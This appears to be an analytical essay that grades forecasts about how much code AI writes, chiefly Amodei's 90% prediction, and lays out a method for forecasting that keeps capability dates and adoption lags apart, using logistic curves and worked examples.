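In October 2025, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* tested the forecast on code at Anthropic, which Redwood considered the most charitable reading. It estimated that AI wrote about 50% of the lines engineers merged, and 90% on only a minority of teams. If one-off scripts count, the share was probably closer to 90%. Anthropic hadn't published a figure, so these estimates rest on public remarks and private conversations with employees.

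Redwood Research also estimated how wrong Amodei had been. If "three to six months" meant an even chance by four and a half months, he was giving roughly a 65% chance of success within six. The post's author had expected a miss and guessed that, had he made a full forecast, it would have beaten Amodei's by a little over one bit. One bit means giving twice the probability to what actually happened, so he would have put the chance of a miss at a bit over 70%, against Amodei's 35%. That advantage is modest, and it is easier to claim after the outcome is known. He now expected AI to reach 90% nine to fifteen months after Amodei's forecast, or between December 2025 and June 2026.

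Amodei defended the forecast several times. In September 2025 he said Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code. The low end of that range clearly misses the forecast, while the high end meets it. In October he told Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and a number of its customers. When Benioff asked whether he meant all of Anthropic's code, he said it was true on many teams but "not uniformly". In February 2026 he told Patel that it had happened "at least at some places", including Anthropic.

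The company's later figures make that last claim doubtful for merged code. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's production codebase, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code and the world* (2026). If the share had passed 90% months earlier, Anthropic would presumably have said so. Amodei may have been counting the one-off scripts as well as merged code.

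Anthropic did pass 90% later in the year. In a November filing for its stock market listing, the company said Claude had written over 90% of contributions to its code in September (Europa Press, *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic*, 2026). A securities filing is more reliable than an interview because a company can be sued for false statements in its filings.

Anthropic's figures for total code output suggest an even higher share. Its engineers produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to The Decoder (2026), and Europa Press gives more than 45 times as much for the third quarter. If they wrote no more by hand than in 2024, AI wrote at least seven-eighths of the code in the second quarter (about 88%) and 44 of every 45 lines in the third (about 98%). On that assumption, Anthropic passed 90% no later than the summer of 2026,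 and "essentially all" fairly describes the third quarter.

AI's share of the work was much lower. In September, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Leading a piece of work is a stricter test than writing its code, and research involves much more than programming. But if Amodei's 90% is read as a share of tasks, even Anthropic was far below that.

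### Other companies

Six months after the forecast, ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development is nowhere* judged it wrong for the industry. The article cited Google's figure of over 25% and Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella's remark that software had written "maybe 20%, 30%" of the code in the company's repositories. The verdict was right, but those figures dated from November 2024 and April 2025, too early to test a September deadline. Google's figure of 50% for autumn 2025 is a better test, and it was still far short of the forecast.

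The table scores each date against what Amodei forecast for it, and late 2026 against the 90% he had expected a year earlier.

| | Anthropic | Large technology firms | Whole industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months (September 2025): 90% | Missed. About 50% of merged lines in October | Missed. 50% at Google in autumn | Missed. 42% in October, among developers who use AI |
| Twelve months (March 2026): essentially all | Probably missed. Over 80% of merged code in May | Missed at Google, with 75% in April | Missed. Agents started 17% of GitHub pull requests |
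| Late 2026: 90% | Reached. Over 90% of contributions in September | Unclear. Google may have got there by October | Missed. Agents generated 47% of developers' code in mid-2026 |

The "unclear" rating for large firms is based on extrapolating Google's share, which rose from 50% to 75% in about six months. On a logistic curve, the rise from 75% to 90% takes just as long, so Google would reach 90% in October 2026 if the growth rate held and Google kept counting the same way.

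A looser definition brings the figure for the whole industry closer to the forecast but still below it. If we count all the code in JetBrains' survey that developers didn't write entirely by hand, the total is about three-quarters.

### Milder verdicts

By the first anniversary of Amodei's forecast, some sceptics had softened. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (March 13, 2026) revisited the forecast, which the blogger had put in his calendar a year earlier, expecting to laugh at it. He now thought AI might well be generating 90% or more of new lines of code, and that Amodei had been wrong mainly in making this sound too simple. He suggested that people might be writing about as much code as before, while AI added a huge amount that nobody would otherwise have written.

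He gave no data, but the argument is sound. Suppose the invented bank's engineers keep writing 10,000 lines a month by hand, and agents add 90,000 lines of tests, charts and small internal tools. AI then writes 90% of the code but hasn't replaced any of the human work. A commenter on the forum version of Redwood's post, *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, had made the same point in October, writing that when a tool is good at one kind of code, people produce much more of that kind.

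Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly collection of dated forecasts, was harsher and called Amodei's forecast "false in the relevant sense", because the number of lines is not a relevant measure. That verdict seems unfair, since lines are the most natural way to measure an amount of code, but the objection is a good reason not to care much about how the forecast turned out.

### Gartner's forecast that was too low

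Gartner (2023), a research and advisory firm, erred the other way by predicting too little adoption. In November 2023, it expected 50% of enterprise software engineers to use AI coding tools by 2027, up from fewer than 5%. By mid-2026, 90% of the professional developers in JetBrains' survey were using coding agents at work every week.

Gartner's forecast covered engineers at large organisations, while JetBrains also surveyed developers at small companies, who may adopt tools sooner. But the forecast was probably still wrong. Only 10% of JetBrains' respondents didn't use agents weekly. If fewer than half of the engineers at large organisations used agents weekly, those engineers could make up at most a fifth of the respondents, even if every other developer used agents. JetBrains' question was also stricter, because Gartner's "coding tools" would include autocomplete.

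On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, going from 5% in November 2023 to 50% at the start of 2027 requires a growth rate, k, of about 0.95 per year. Reaching 90% by mid-2026 requires a k of about 2. If JetBrains' figure is roughly right for large organisations, adoption therefore grew about twice as fast as Gartner expected. Gartner's forecast was still technically correct, since 90% exceeds 50%, but a company that relied on it would have planned for far too few users.

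Gartner forecast how many engineers would use AI coding tools at all, and Amodei forecast how much of the code AI would write. Use of the tools grew faster than Gartner expected, and AI's share of the code grew more slowly than Amodei expected. Both results can be true because the forecasts were about different things.

### Other forecasts with dates

Taylor lists a forecast by the AI researcher Julian Schrittwieser that models would be able to work autonomously for full eight-hour days by mid-2026. Schrittwieser gave no success rate in the sentence Taylor quotes. If 50% is enough, the forecast came true, because Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours in February. If the required rate is 80%, the 50% horizon has to reach 32 hours, assuming the same curve as in the earlier example (b equal to 1). At one doubling every 131 days, that would have taken until about August, slightly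 too late.

Mark Zuckerberg guessed in 2025 that within 12 to 18 months AI would write most of the code for Meta's work on its internal coding agents, and said he didn't mean autocomplete. His forecast is better worded than Amodei's because it names the project and excludes the weakest kind of help. Scoring it would require Meta's internal records.

Munis (2026) reported in *‘It’s going to be painful for a lot of people’* that in February 2026 Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, thought the job title "software engineer" could be gone by the end of the year. With less than a month left, that isn't going to happen. Even Anthropic still measures its output per engineer. The work has changed more than the title. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that a smaller share of the company's hiring was for junior technical positions, and that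 hiring managers put more weight on judgement and less on implementation.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project scored the first year of its own scenario, *AI 2027*, and found that measurable progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, something the scenario placed a year ahead would take about a year and a half. Even so, the group has since moved its forecast dates for the Automated Coder earlier.

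In December 2024, Ajeya Cotra made forecasts about AI for the end of 2025, which she later reviewed on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. Her forecasts were somewhat too high for benchmark scores and much too low for AI companies' revenue. Revenue depends on both what the models can do and how widely they are adopted. Since revenue far exceeded her forecast even though the models scored somewhat lower than she expected, she probably underestimated adoption.

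### Where the errors came from

Anthropic's own results help separate the two kinds of delay in Amodei's case. Slow purchasing can't explain the delay at Anthropic itself, which lasted from September 2025 until some time in the first three quarters of 2026. So most of it was probably a capability error, meaning that the models weren't yet good enough for the harder code. Habit may explain some of it, since a few teams reached 90% much earlier with the same models.

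Other companies could buy almost the same models, yet agents were writing only about half of developers' code in mid-2026. If Amodei meant the whole industry, much of the remaining error in his forecast comes from slow adoption. Some of it could also come from work the models couldn't do, especially on old programs without good tests.

Gartner misjudged adoption, perhaps because it first misjudged capability. Its analysts wrote more than a year before coding agents began to spread. Cherny misjudged how companies organise jobs, which depends on managers as well as models.

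Unclear wording may have caused as much argument as either kind of error. Amodei's forecast came true about a year late or less for lines of code at Anthropic, but it has not yet come true for the industry and is far from true for tasks. His critics and defenders could each choose the reading that suited them. When The Information asked Claude to grade the forecast at six months, Claude gave it an F as a forecast about "all code".

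These cases can't establish that forecasters generally overestimate AI or underestimate its users. Taylor found that most of the evaluated forecasts about 2025 overestimated AI, but noted that people who make striking short-term forecasts tend to expect rapid progress. Amodei's forecast is famous partly because it was bold. A cautious forecast that AI would write 40% of code by late 2026 would have attracted little attention, even if it proved accurate.

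A larger record helps only somewhat. The State of AI Report, an annual review that grades its own predictions, has scored 69 forecasts, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Its success rate is 48%, with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way, even assuming the forecasts are independent. For someone with two hits in six, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 70%. A success rate also depends on how hard the questions are, so forecasters can raise theirs with easy predictions, such as that next year's models will be better than this year's.

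## How to build a forecast with separate capability and adoption parts

Amodei and Gartner each gave a single figure for a result that depended on both what AI could do and how quickly people took it up. When such a forecast misses, it is hard to tell which part was wrong. A forecaster can avoid this by estimating the capability date and the adoption lag separately, and combining them only at the end:

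1. Name the milestone, including its reliability and cost, and the companies or code that the forecast covers.
2. Give probabilities for a range of capability dates.
3. For each type of organisation, draw an adoption curve that starts from the capability date.
4. Combine the curves, weighting each type of organisation by its share of the code.
5. If the question is about finished software, adjust for how much of the extra code reaches users.

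### The formula

Steps 2 to 4 amount to this:

U(T) = Σ_c p(c) × Σ_g w_g × A_g(T − c)

T is the date the forecast is for. Each c is a possible capability date, and p(c) is its probability. Each g is a type of organisation, and w_g is its share of all new code. The adoption curve A_g(T − c) gives the share of its code that type g has handed over to AI when T − c years have passed since the capability date. It is zero if the capability date is later than T. U(T) is the share of all code that the forecaster expects organisations to have handed over by date T.

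Each adoption curve can be logistic, like Griliches's for hybrid corn. It needs a ceiling, a midpoint and a width. Width here means the time adoption takes to go from 10% to 90% of the ceiling.

For a question about finished software, the last step is roughly:

gain in output = U(T) × G × R

G is the percentage by which AI increases the amount of code where companies use it, and R, the pass-through, is the fraction of that gain that reaches finished software.

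### A worked example

Suppose the milestone is an agent that can complete 95% of ordinary coding tasks alone, from the issue to a pull request that passes review, for less than an engineer would cost. The forecast covers new code at American companies, and the capability date is July 2028. All the numbers below are invented, and every ceiling is 100%.

| | Share of code | Midpoint (years after capability date) | Width (years) | Use in July 2029 | Use in July 2031 |
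|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies and startups | 10% | 0.25 | 0.5 | Almost 100% | 100% |
| Large technology firms | 30% | 1 | 1.5 | 50% | Almost 100% |
| Other enterprises | 60% | 3 | 4 | 10% | 50% |
| All | 100% | | | 31% | 70% |

The total for July 2029 is 0.1 × 100% + 0.3 × 50% + 0.6 × 10%, or 31%. (A logistic curve never starts at exactly zero, so these curves also give about 5% use on the capability date itself. That is too high, but it makes little difference a year later.)

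The next table changes one part of the forecast at a time:

| | July 2029 | July 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| Original forecast | 31% | 70% |
| Capability date one year earlier | 53% | 85% |
| Midpoint and width halved for other enterprises | 40% | 98% |

For 2029, the capability date matters more. An extra year lets the large technology firms nearly finish switching and also increases adoption at the other enterprises. By 2031 the first two groups have finished in any case, so the forecast depends almost entirely on how fast banks, insurers and manufacturers adopt. This pattern comes partly from the size of the two changes. A forecaster who was sure of the capability date to within three months, but thought the enterprise midpoint could be anywhere from one year to six, would have reason to focus on the lag even in the short run.

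The three-year midpoint for other enterprises is the hardest number to justify. The innovations Mansfield studied took an average of 7.8 years to reach half the large firms in an industry, but nearly all of them required heavy equipment. In JetBrains' survey, agents were generating 47% of developers' code about a year and a half after interactive agents began to spread, although the agents also improved greatly in that time. The main support for three years is that it lies between these two figures.

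The weights can also change. If agents lead AI companies and startups to write ten times as much code while everyone else writes the same amount, their share of all code rises from 10% to 53%. Use in July 2029 is then 64% instead of 31%, even though no other company has adopted sooner. This is a realistic concern, given how fast Anthropic's own code output has grown. A forecaster who cares about how companies work should fix the weights as of a stated date, or weight by the number of engineers.

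To forecast output, suppose agents double the amount of code wherever companies use them, so G is 100%. At the firms Chen and Stratton studied, finished work grew by at most about two-fifths as much as lines of code. Output in July 2029 is 12% higher if R is 0.4 and 3% higher if R is 0.1. This fourfold difference makes pass-through a bigger source of uncertainty here than a one-year error in the capability date, which would change the 12% to 21%. R probably also falls as G grows, because reviewers can check only a limited amount of code.

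### When the capability date is uncertain

The example used a single capability date, but nobody knows the date that precisely. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance to July 2027, 40% to July 2028, 20% to July 2029 and 20% to some time after July 2030. The same adoption curves give these results for July 2030:

| Capability date | Probability | Use in July 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2027 | 20% | 70% |
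| July 2028 | 40% | 53% |
| July 2029 | 20% | 31% |
| After July 2030 | 20% | 0% |

The probability-weighted average for use is 42%. Using only the median date, July 2028, would give 53%, because it ignores the chance that the ability arrives too late to matter.

A question about whether companies will have handed over more than half of their code needs a different calculation. The share passes 50% only if the capability date is July 2028 or earlier, so the probability is 60%. A full forecast would also assign probabilities to several versions of the adoption curves, so the answer would depend less on whether one curve ends up just above or just below 50%.

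### Fitting a curve to GitHub's figures

Extending a line through usage data is not a substitute for forecasting capability and adoption separately. For example, a forecaster might extrapolate from GitHub's figures for 2026, which show that agents started 17% of pull requests in March and just over 40% in September.

On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, the odds (the share of pull requests started by agents divided by the remaining share) grow by the same factor in each equal period. The odds were 17/83, or 0.20, in March and 40/60, or 0.67, in September, so they grew by a factor of 3.25 in six months. A share of 90% means odds of 9, which is 13.5 times September's. At the same growth rate, that takes about 13 months, so agents would start 90% of pull requests in October 2027.

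Now suppose the ceiling is 60%, because people keep the rest of the work or agents can't do it. This curve passes through the same two points exactly, but it never reaches 90%. Two points aren't enough to calculate the speed, midpoint and ceiling, so the forecaster has to choose the ceiling, and that choice determines whether and when the curve reaches 90%.

Even with the ceiling fixed at 100%, rounding changes the forecast date. If "more than 40%" meant 44%, agents would reach 90% in 11 months instead of 13. If GitHub got better at detecting agents, that would also look like faster growth.

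AI World's figures for critical open-source projects are much lower, at 2% in October 2025 and 10% in May 2026. But their odds grew slightly faster, and by the same calculation they would reach 90% in November 2027, a month after GitHub's date. The similar dates don't confirm each other, because both depend on the same assumed ceiling. The maintainers of critical projects also have good reasons to stop well short of 90%.

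For March 2027, the GitHub curve with the higher ceiling gives 68% and the other gives 55%, so a third figure could help a lot in choosing between them if GitHub counts it the same way. It still wouldn't give the adoption lag, because a curve fitted to these data combines capability and adoption. The curve will continue to hold only if both keep advancing at about the same pace.

### When the two parts affect each other

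Models keep improving while companies are still adopting earlier ones, but in the formula a capability arrives once and companies then adopt it at their own speed. A forecaster can account for this improvement by giving each kind of work its own capability date. Suppose half the code at other enterprises is well tested, with a capability date of July 2028, and half is old code with few tests, with a date of July 2030. By July 2031, these enterprises would have handed over 50% of the first kind of code and 10% of the second to AI. That is 30% overall, instead of the 50% in the original example.

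That may be too low, because the enterprises will already be using agents for other work by the time agents can handle the old code. If this halves the midpoint and width for the second kind of work, the enterprises hand over 25% of it in the first year, and the overall figure rises to 38%.

Better models can also shorten the adoption lag for work that AI could already do, because companies buy a more useful product sooner. The adoption curve should therefore depend on how good the forecaster expects models to be two or three years after the capability date, when most enterprises are deciding whether to adopt.

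Adoption also affects capability, because customers' payments help fund the next models. *Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds (2023)*, which discusses an earlier model of AI's effect on the economy, explains how smaller gains from automation can limit later models. If automation raises output by half instead of doubling it, companies have less to invest in research and computing power, so their largest training runs are smaller and the resulting models can automate less.

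This feedback takes time. The research organisation Epoch AI cites data on 635 chip factories that took about 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of construction to production. AI companies also order data centres a year or two before they need them. Slow sales to banks in 2027 would therefore do little to delay a capability expected in 2028, but they could easily delay one expected in 2031. Investors who expect sales to recover may also keep paying for new data centres while sales are weak. AI companies' own use of AI speeds up research much sooner.

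All this means that errors in the two parts tend to go together. Take a forecast for July 2029, with two possible capability dates and two possible speeds for other enterprises:

| | Slow enterprises (midpoint 3 years) | Fast enterprises (midpoint 1.5 years) |
|---|---|---|
| Capability date July 2028 | 31% | 40% |
| Capability date July 2027 | 53% | 83% |

If the two capability dates are equally likely, the two adoption speeds are equally likely, and date and speed are independent, each cell has a 25% chance. If an early date always comes with fast adoption and a late date with slow adoption, there is a 50% chance of 83% use and a 50% chance of 31% use. Expected use rises only from 52% to 57%, but the chance of 83% use doubles. A forecaster who treats the two parts as independent when they are linked this way will be too confident of a result in the middle.

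The forecaster's own opinions add to the correlation. Someone who underestimates AI will probably expect it to arrive late and companies to find little use for it.

The correlation can also run the other way, with earlier capability leading to a longer lag. Suppose the invented bank can't use agents until a new computer system is ready in 2029. If the capability arrives a year earlier, the bank's lag becomes a year longer, and it hands over its code on the same date. To the extent that enterprises are waiting for something other than AI, the 53% for an early capability date in the worked example is too high.

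### GATE, a model with almost no adoption lag

*GATE* (2025), an economic model from Epoch AI, follows the loop between investment and capability in much more detail. Investment pays for chips and research, which increase AI's effective computing power (computing power adjusted for better algorithms). This lets AI do a larger share of the economy's tasks, which raises output, and part of the extra output is reinvested in AI. Ryan Greenblatt, who reviewed the paper, thought it handled this reinvestment better than earlier models.

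GATE barely models how long companies take to adopt AI. It assumes a planner who runs the whole economy for the benefit of consumers and uses AI for a task as soon as the benefits exceed the costs. The planner still faces delays because expanding the chip supply quickly is very expensive, and an optional setting prevents workers from moving to other tasks when AI takes over theirs. The model doesn't include delays such as the time a bank's lawyers take to approve a contract.

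Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, acknowledge that sceptics have criticised the GATE model for leaving out diffusion. They explain that full automation in GATE means that AI can do every task, not that it actually does them all. In this respect GATE gives a capability forecast, followed by an estimate of what would happen if everyone used the capability promptly.

With its standard settings, the model projects world economic growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. It also puts the optimal level of AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion. Real investment was far lower, and they suggest several possible reasons, such as uncertainty about returns and AI companies' inability to capture all the benefits, but can't identify the main one. Epoch AI describes the results as forecasts conditional on the model's assumptions, not as its own predictions.

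A forecaster has to include the adoption lag inside GATE's reinvestment loop. Multiplying GATE's share of automatable tasks by an adoption curve afterward would correct only part of the problem. GATE's projections would already include reinvestment of output that slow companies hadn't yet produced, so later capabilities would still arrive too early.

### Anthropic's scenarios for 2030

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) include adoption explicitly in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, which Anthropic published in September. Their model has one logistic curve for the share of work that AI affects and another for how much of that work people do with AI. A separate number gives the fraction of this use in which AI works alone, so capability, adoption and autonomy can each vary. The model covers the whole American economy, but the same structure would work for software.

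| | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work that AI affects | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI (the two multiplied) | 1.4% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Share of AI use in which AI works alone | Depends on scenario | 50% | 75% | 90% |

In the substantial scenario, use grows about 8.6-fold. Capability contributes a factor of 2.1 and adoption a factor of 4, so slow adoption would leave use further below this forecast than slow progress in AI would. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, an interactive version of the model, describes an economy in which AI can do half of all knowledge work by 2030 but people still do most of it without AI.

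The table also shows that different combinations of capability and adoption can produce similar total use. Extreme capability with modest adoption gives 0.5 × 0.2, or 10% of all work, while modest capability with extreme adoption gives 0.2 × 0.6, or 12%. An economist who saw only these totals could hardly tell the two cases apart, but in the first, wider adoption could still increase AI use several times over without better models.

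The three published scenarios leave out both of these combinations because capability and adoption rise together from one scenario to the next. That is reasonable if the two are correlated, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow adoption of very capable AI. Users of the interactive version can choose such a combination.

A more serious problem is that the 2026 and 2030 values measure different things. The 14% for 2026 comes from observed exposure, which is based on what people used Claude for, while the 2030 values come from the range of ratings of what AI could feasibly do. Part of the rise from 14% to 30% may therefore reflect the change from measuring use to measuring ability. If AI could already have affected 30% of work in 2026, the same 1.4% of all work would mean that people did less than 5% of the affected work with AI. All the growth in the substantial scenario would then come from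 adoption.

Korinek and colleagues were more careful with the adoption figure. In late 2025, 18% of firms used AI, or 32% if larger firms are given more weight. The researchers set adoption at only 10% because firms that use AI use it for few of their tasks and only some of the time. Their starting point may still be too low. In the survey by Bick and colleagues, American workers were already using generative AI in about 6% of their working hours in August 2025, although using AI for an hour does not mean that AI did an hour of work.

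Korinek and colleagues assign no probabilities to their scenarios and state that the scenarios are not predictions. To turn them into a forecast, someone would have to estimate how likely each combination of capability and adoption is. The model also omits some of the feedback from AI to research, and more than one outside reviewer thought it might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

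### Questions that somebody can score

For the same project, Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026 and asked about ability and use separately. 24% thought AI could already build and maintain a working software product as well as a skilled professional, 58% thought it would be able to by 2030, and 27% said it never would. When asked how much people would use AI at work in 2030 for the tasks it could do, respondents gave a median answer of 40%. Asking about ability and use separately is a good design to copy, although the public is a poor source of dates for AI coding.

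A few rules make such questions possible to score:

- Fix the test for a capability question in advance. For example, by the end of 2027, will an agent on general sale fix at least 80% of 200 bug reports from old business software, for under $100 each and without help? An independent group should choose the reports beforehand and keep them private, so that developers can't train on them.
- State the numerator, the denominator and the source for an adoption question. For example, will GitHub report that agents started at least 70% of pull requests in September 2027? The two curves fitted above give 88% and 59% for that month, so the answer would also help to settle the ceiling.
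- Choose a measure close to what matters. A first draft is not a merged change, and a merged change is not a working feature. Jay Parikh, a Microsoft executive, said at GitHub's own conference that completed work was the output that mattered, but the company's figures don't measure it.
- Say what happens if the source changes. Stack Overflow and the Census Bureau both changed their questions on AI use, so a question based on either should become void if the wording changes.
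- Ask conditional questions about the lag. If an agent passes the bug test by the end of 2027, will at least a quarter of large American banks let agents fix bugs without supervision by the end of 2029? If no agent passes in time, the question is void, and a forecaster who was wrong about capability isn't penalised again for adoption.
- Ask for probabilities at several dates or thresholds. "Over 50% by 2029" treats 49% and 5% as the same result.

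*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also recommends conditional questions, along with concrete events that should make governments revise their plans. One of its examples is AI that can autonomously complete software projects lasting several weeks. People would still argue about whether this had happened. Sumner's translation of Bun replaced about three years of engineers' work but took 11 days under his supervision, so people could reasonably disagree about whether it was autonomous or lasted several weeks.

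Once the outcome is known, the forecaster can find out which part was wrong by putting the actual capability date into the original adoption curves. Suppose the forecast was that agents would pass the capability test in July 2028 and that use would reach 31% in July 2029, but actual use turns out to be 53%. If agents passed in July 2027, the curves would have given 53%, so only the capability date was wrong. If agents passed in July 2028, companies adopted faster than the curves allowed. The 31% forecast could also come true by luck, if agents passed earlier than forecast and companies adopted more slowly, and it would then do well on a single combined score despite both errors.

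### What new evidence should change

| New observation | What to change |
|---|---|
| A new model passes the fixed test | Capability date |
| Use jumps within weeks of a new model's release, at companies that already used the old one | Capability date for the work they do |
| Use keeps rising at companies that have kept the same model | Adoption curve: shorter lag if the rise is faster than expected |
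| Banks approve agents in three months instead of a year | Adoption curve for other enterprises |
| An agent does well in a bank's trial, but the bank still doesn't use it a year later | Capability date earlier for that kind of work, adoption lag longer |
| Use stays at about 60% through several new models | Ceiling |
| Companies produce more code but no more finished software | Pass-through |
| AI companies cancel data centres because sales are weak | Adoption now, and capability dates more than about two years away |
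| Agents' share of pull requests rises, with no sign of why | Total use, but neither part on its own |
| A survey reports more use after changing its questions | Nothing |

Some observations fit more than one row. AI World found that maintainers rejected a smaller share of agents' pull requests as agents submitted more of them. Better agents could explain that result, but so could tired reviewers, and only better agents would be a reason to move the capability date.

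A forecaster can rule out a ceiling once use passes it. Suppose the forecast gives a 50% chance to a ceiling of 50%, a 30% chance to one of 80% and a 20% chance to one of 100%. If use reaches 55%, the lowest ceiling is impossible. Use was bound to pass 50% under either of the others, so their chances should keep the ratio of three to two and become 60% and 40%. Epoch AI's documentation for GATE uses the same starting numbers in an example about investors, but splits the lowest ceiling's 50% equally between the other two and gets 55% and 45%. That is a slight mistake, because it favours the highest ceiling without evidence.
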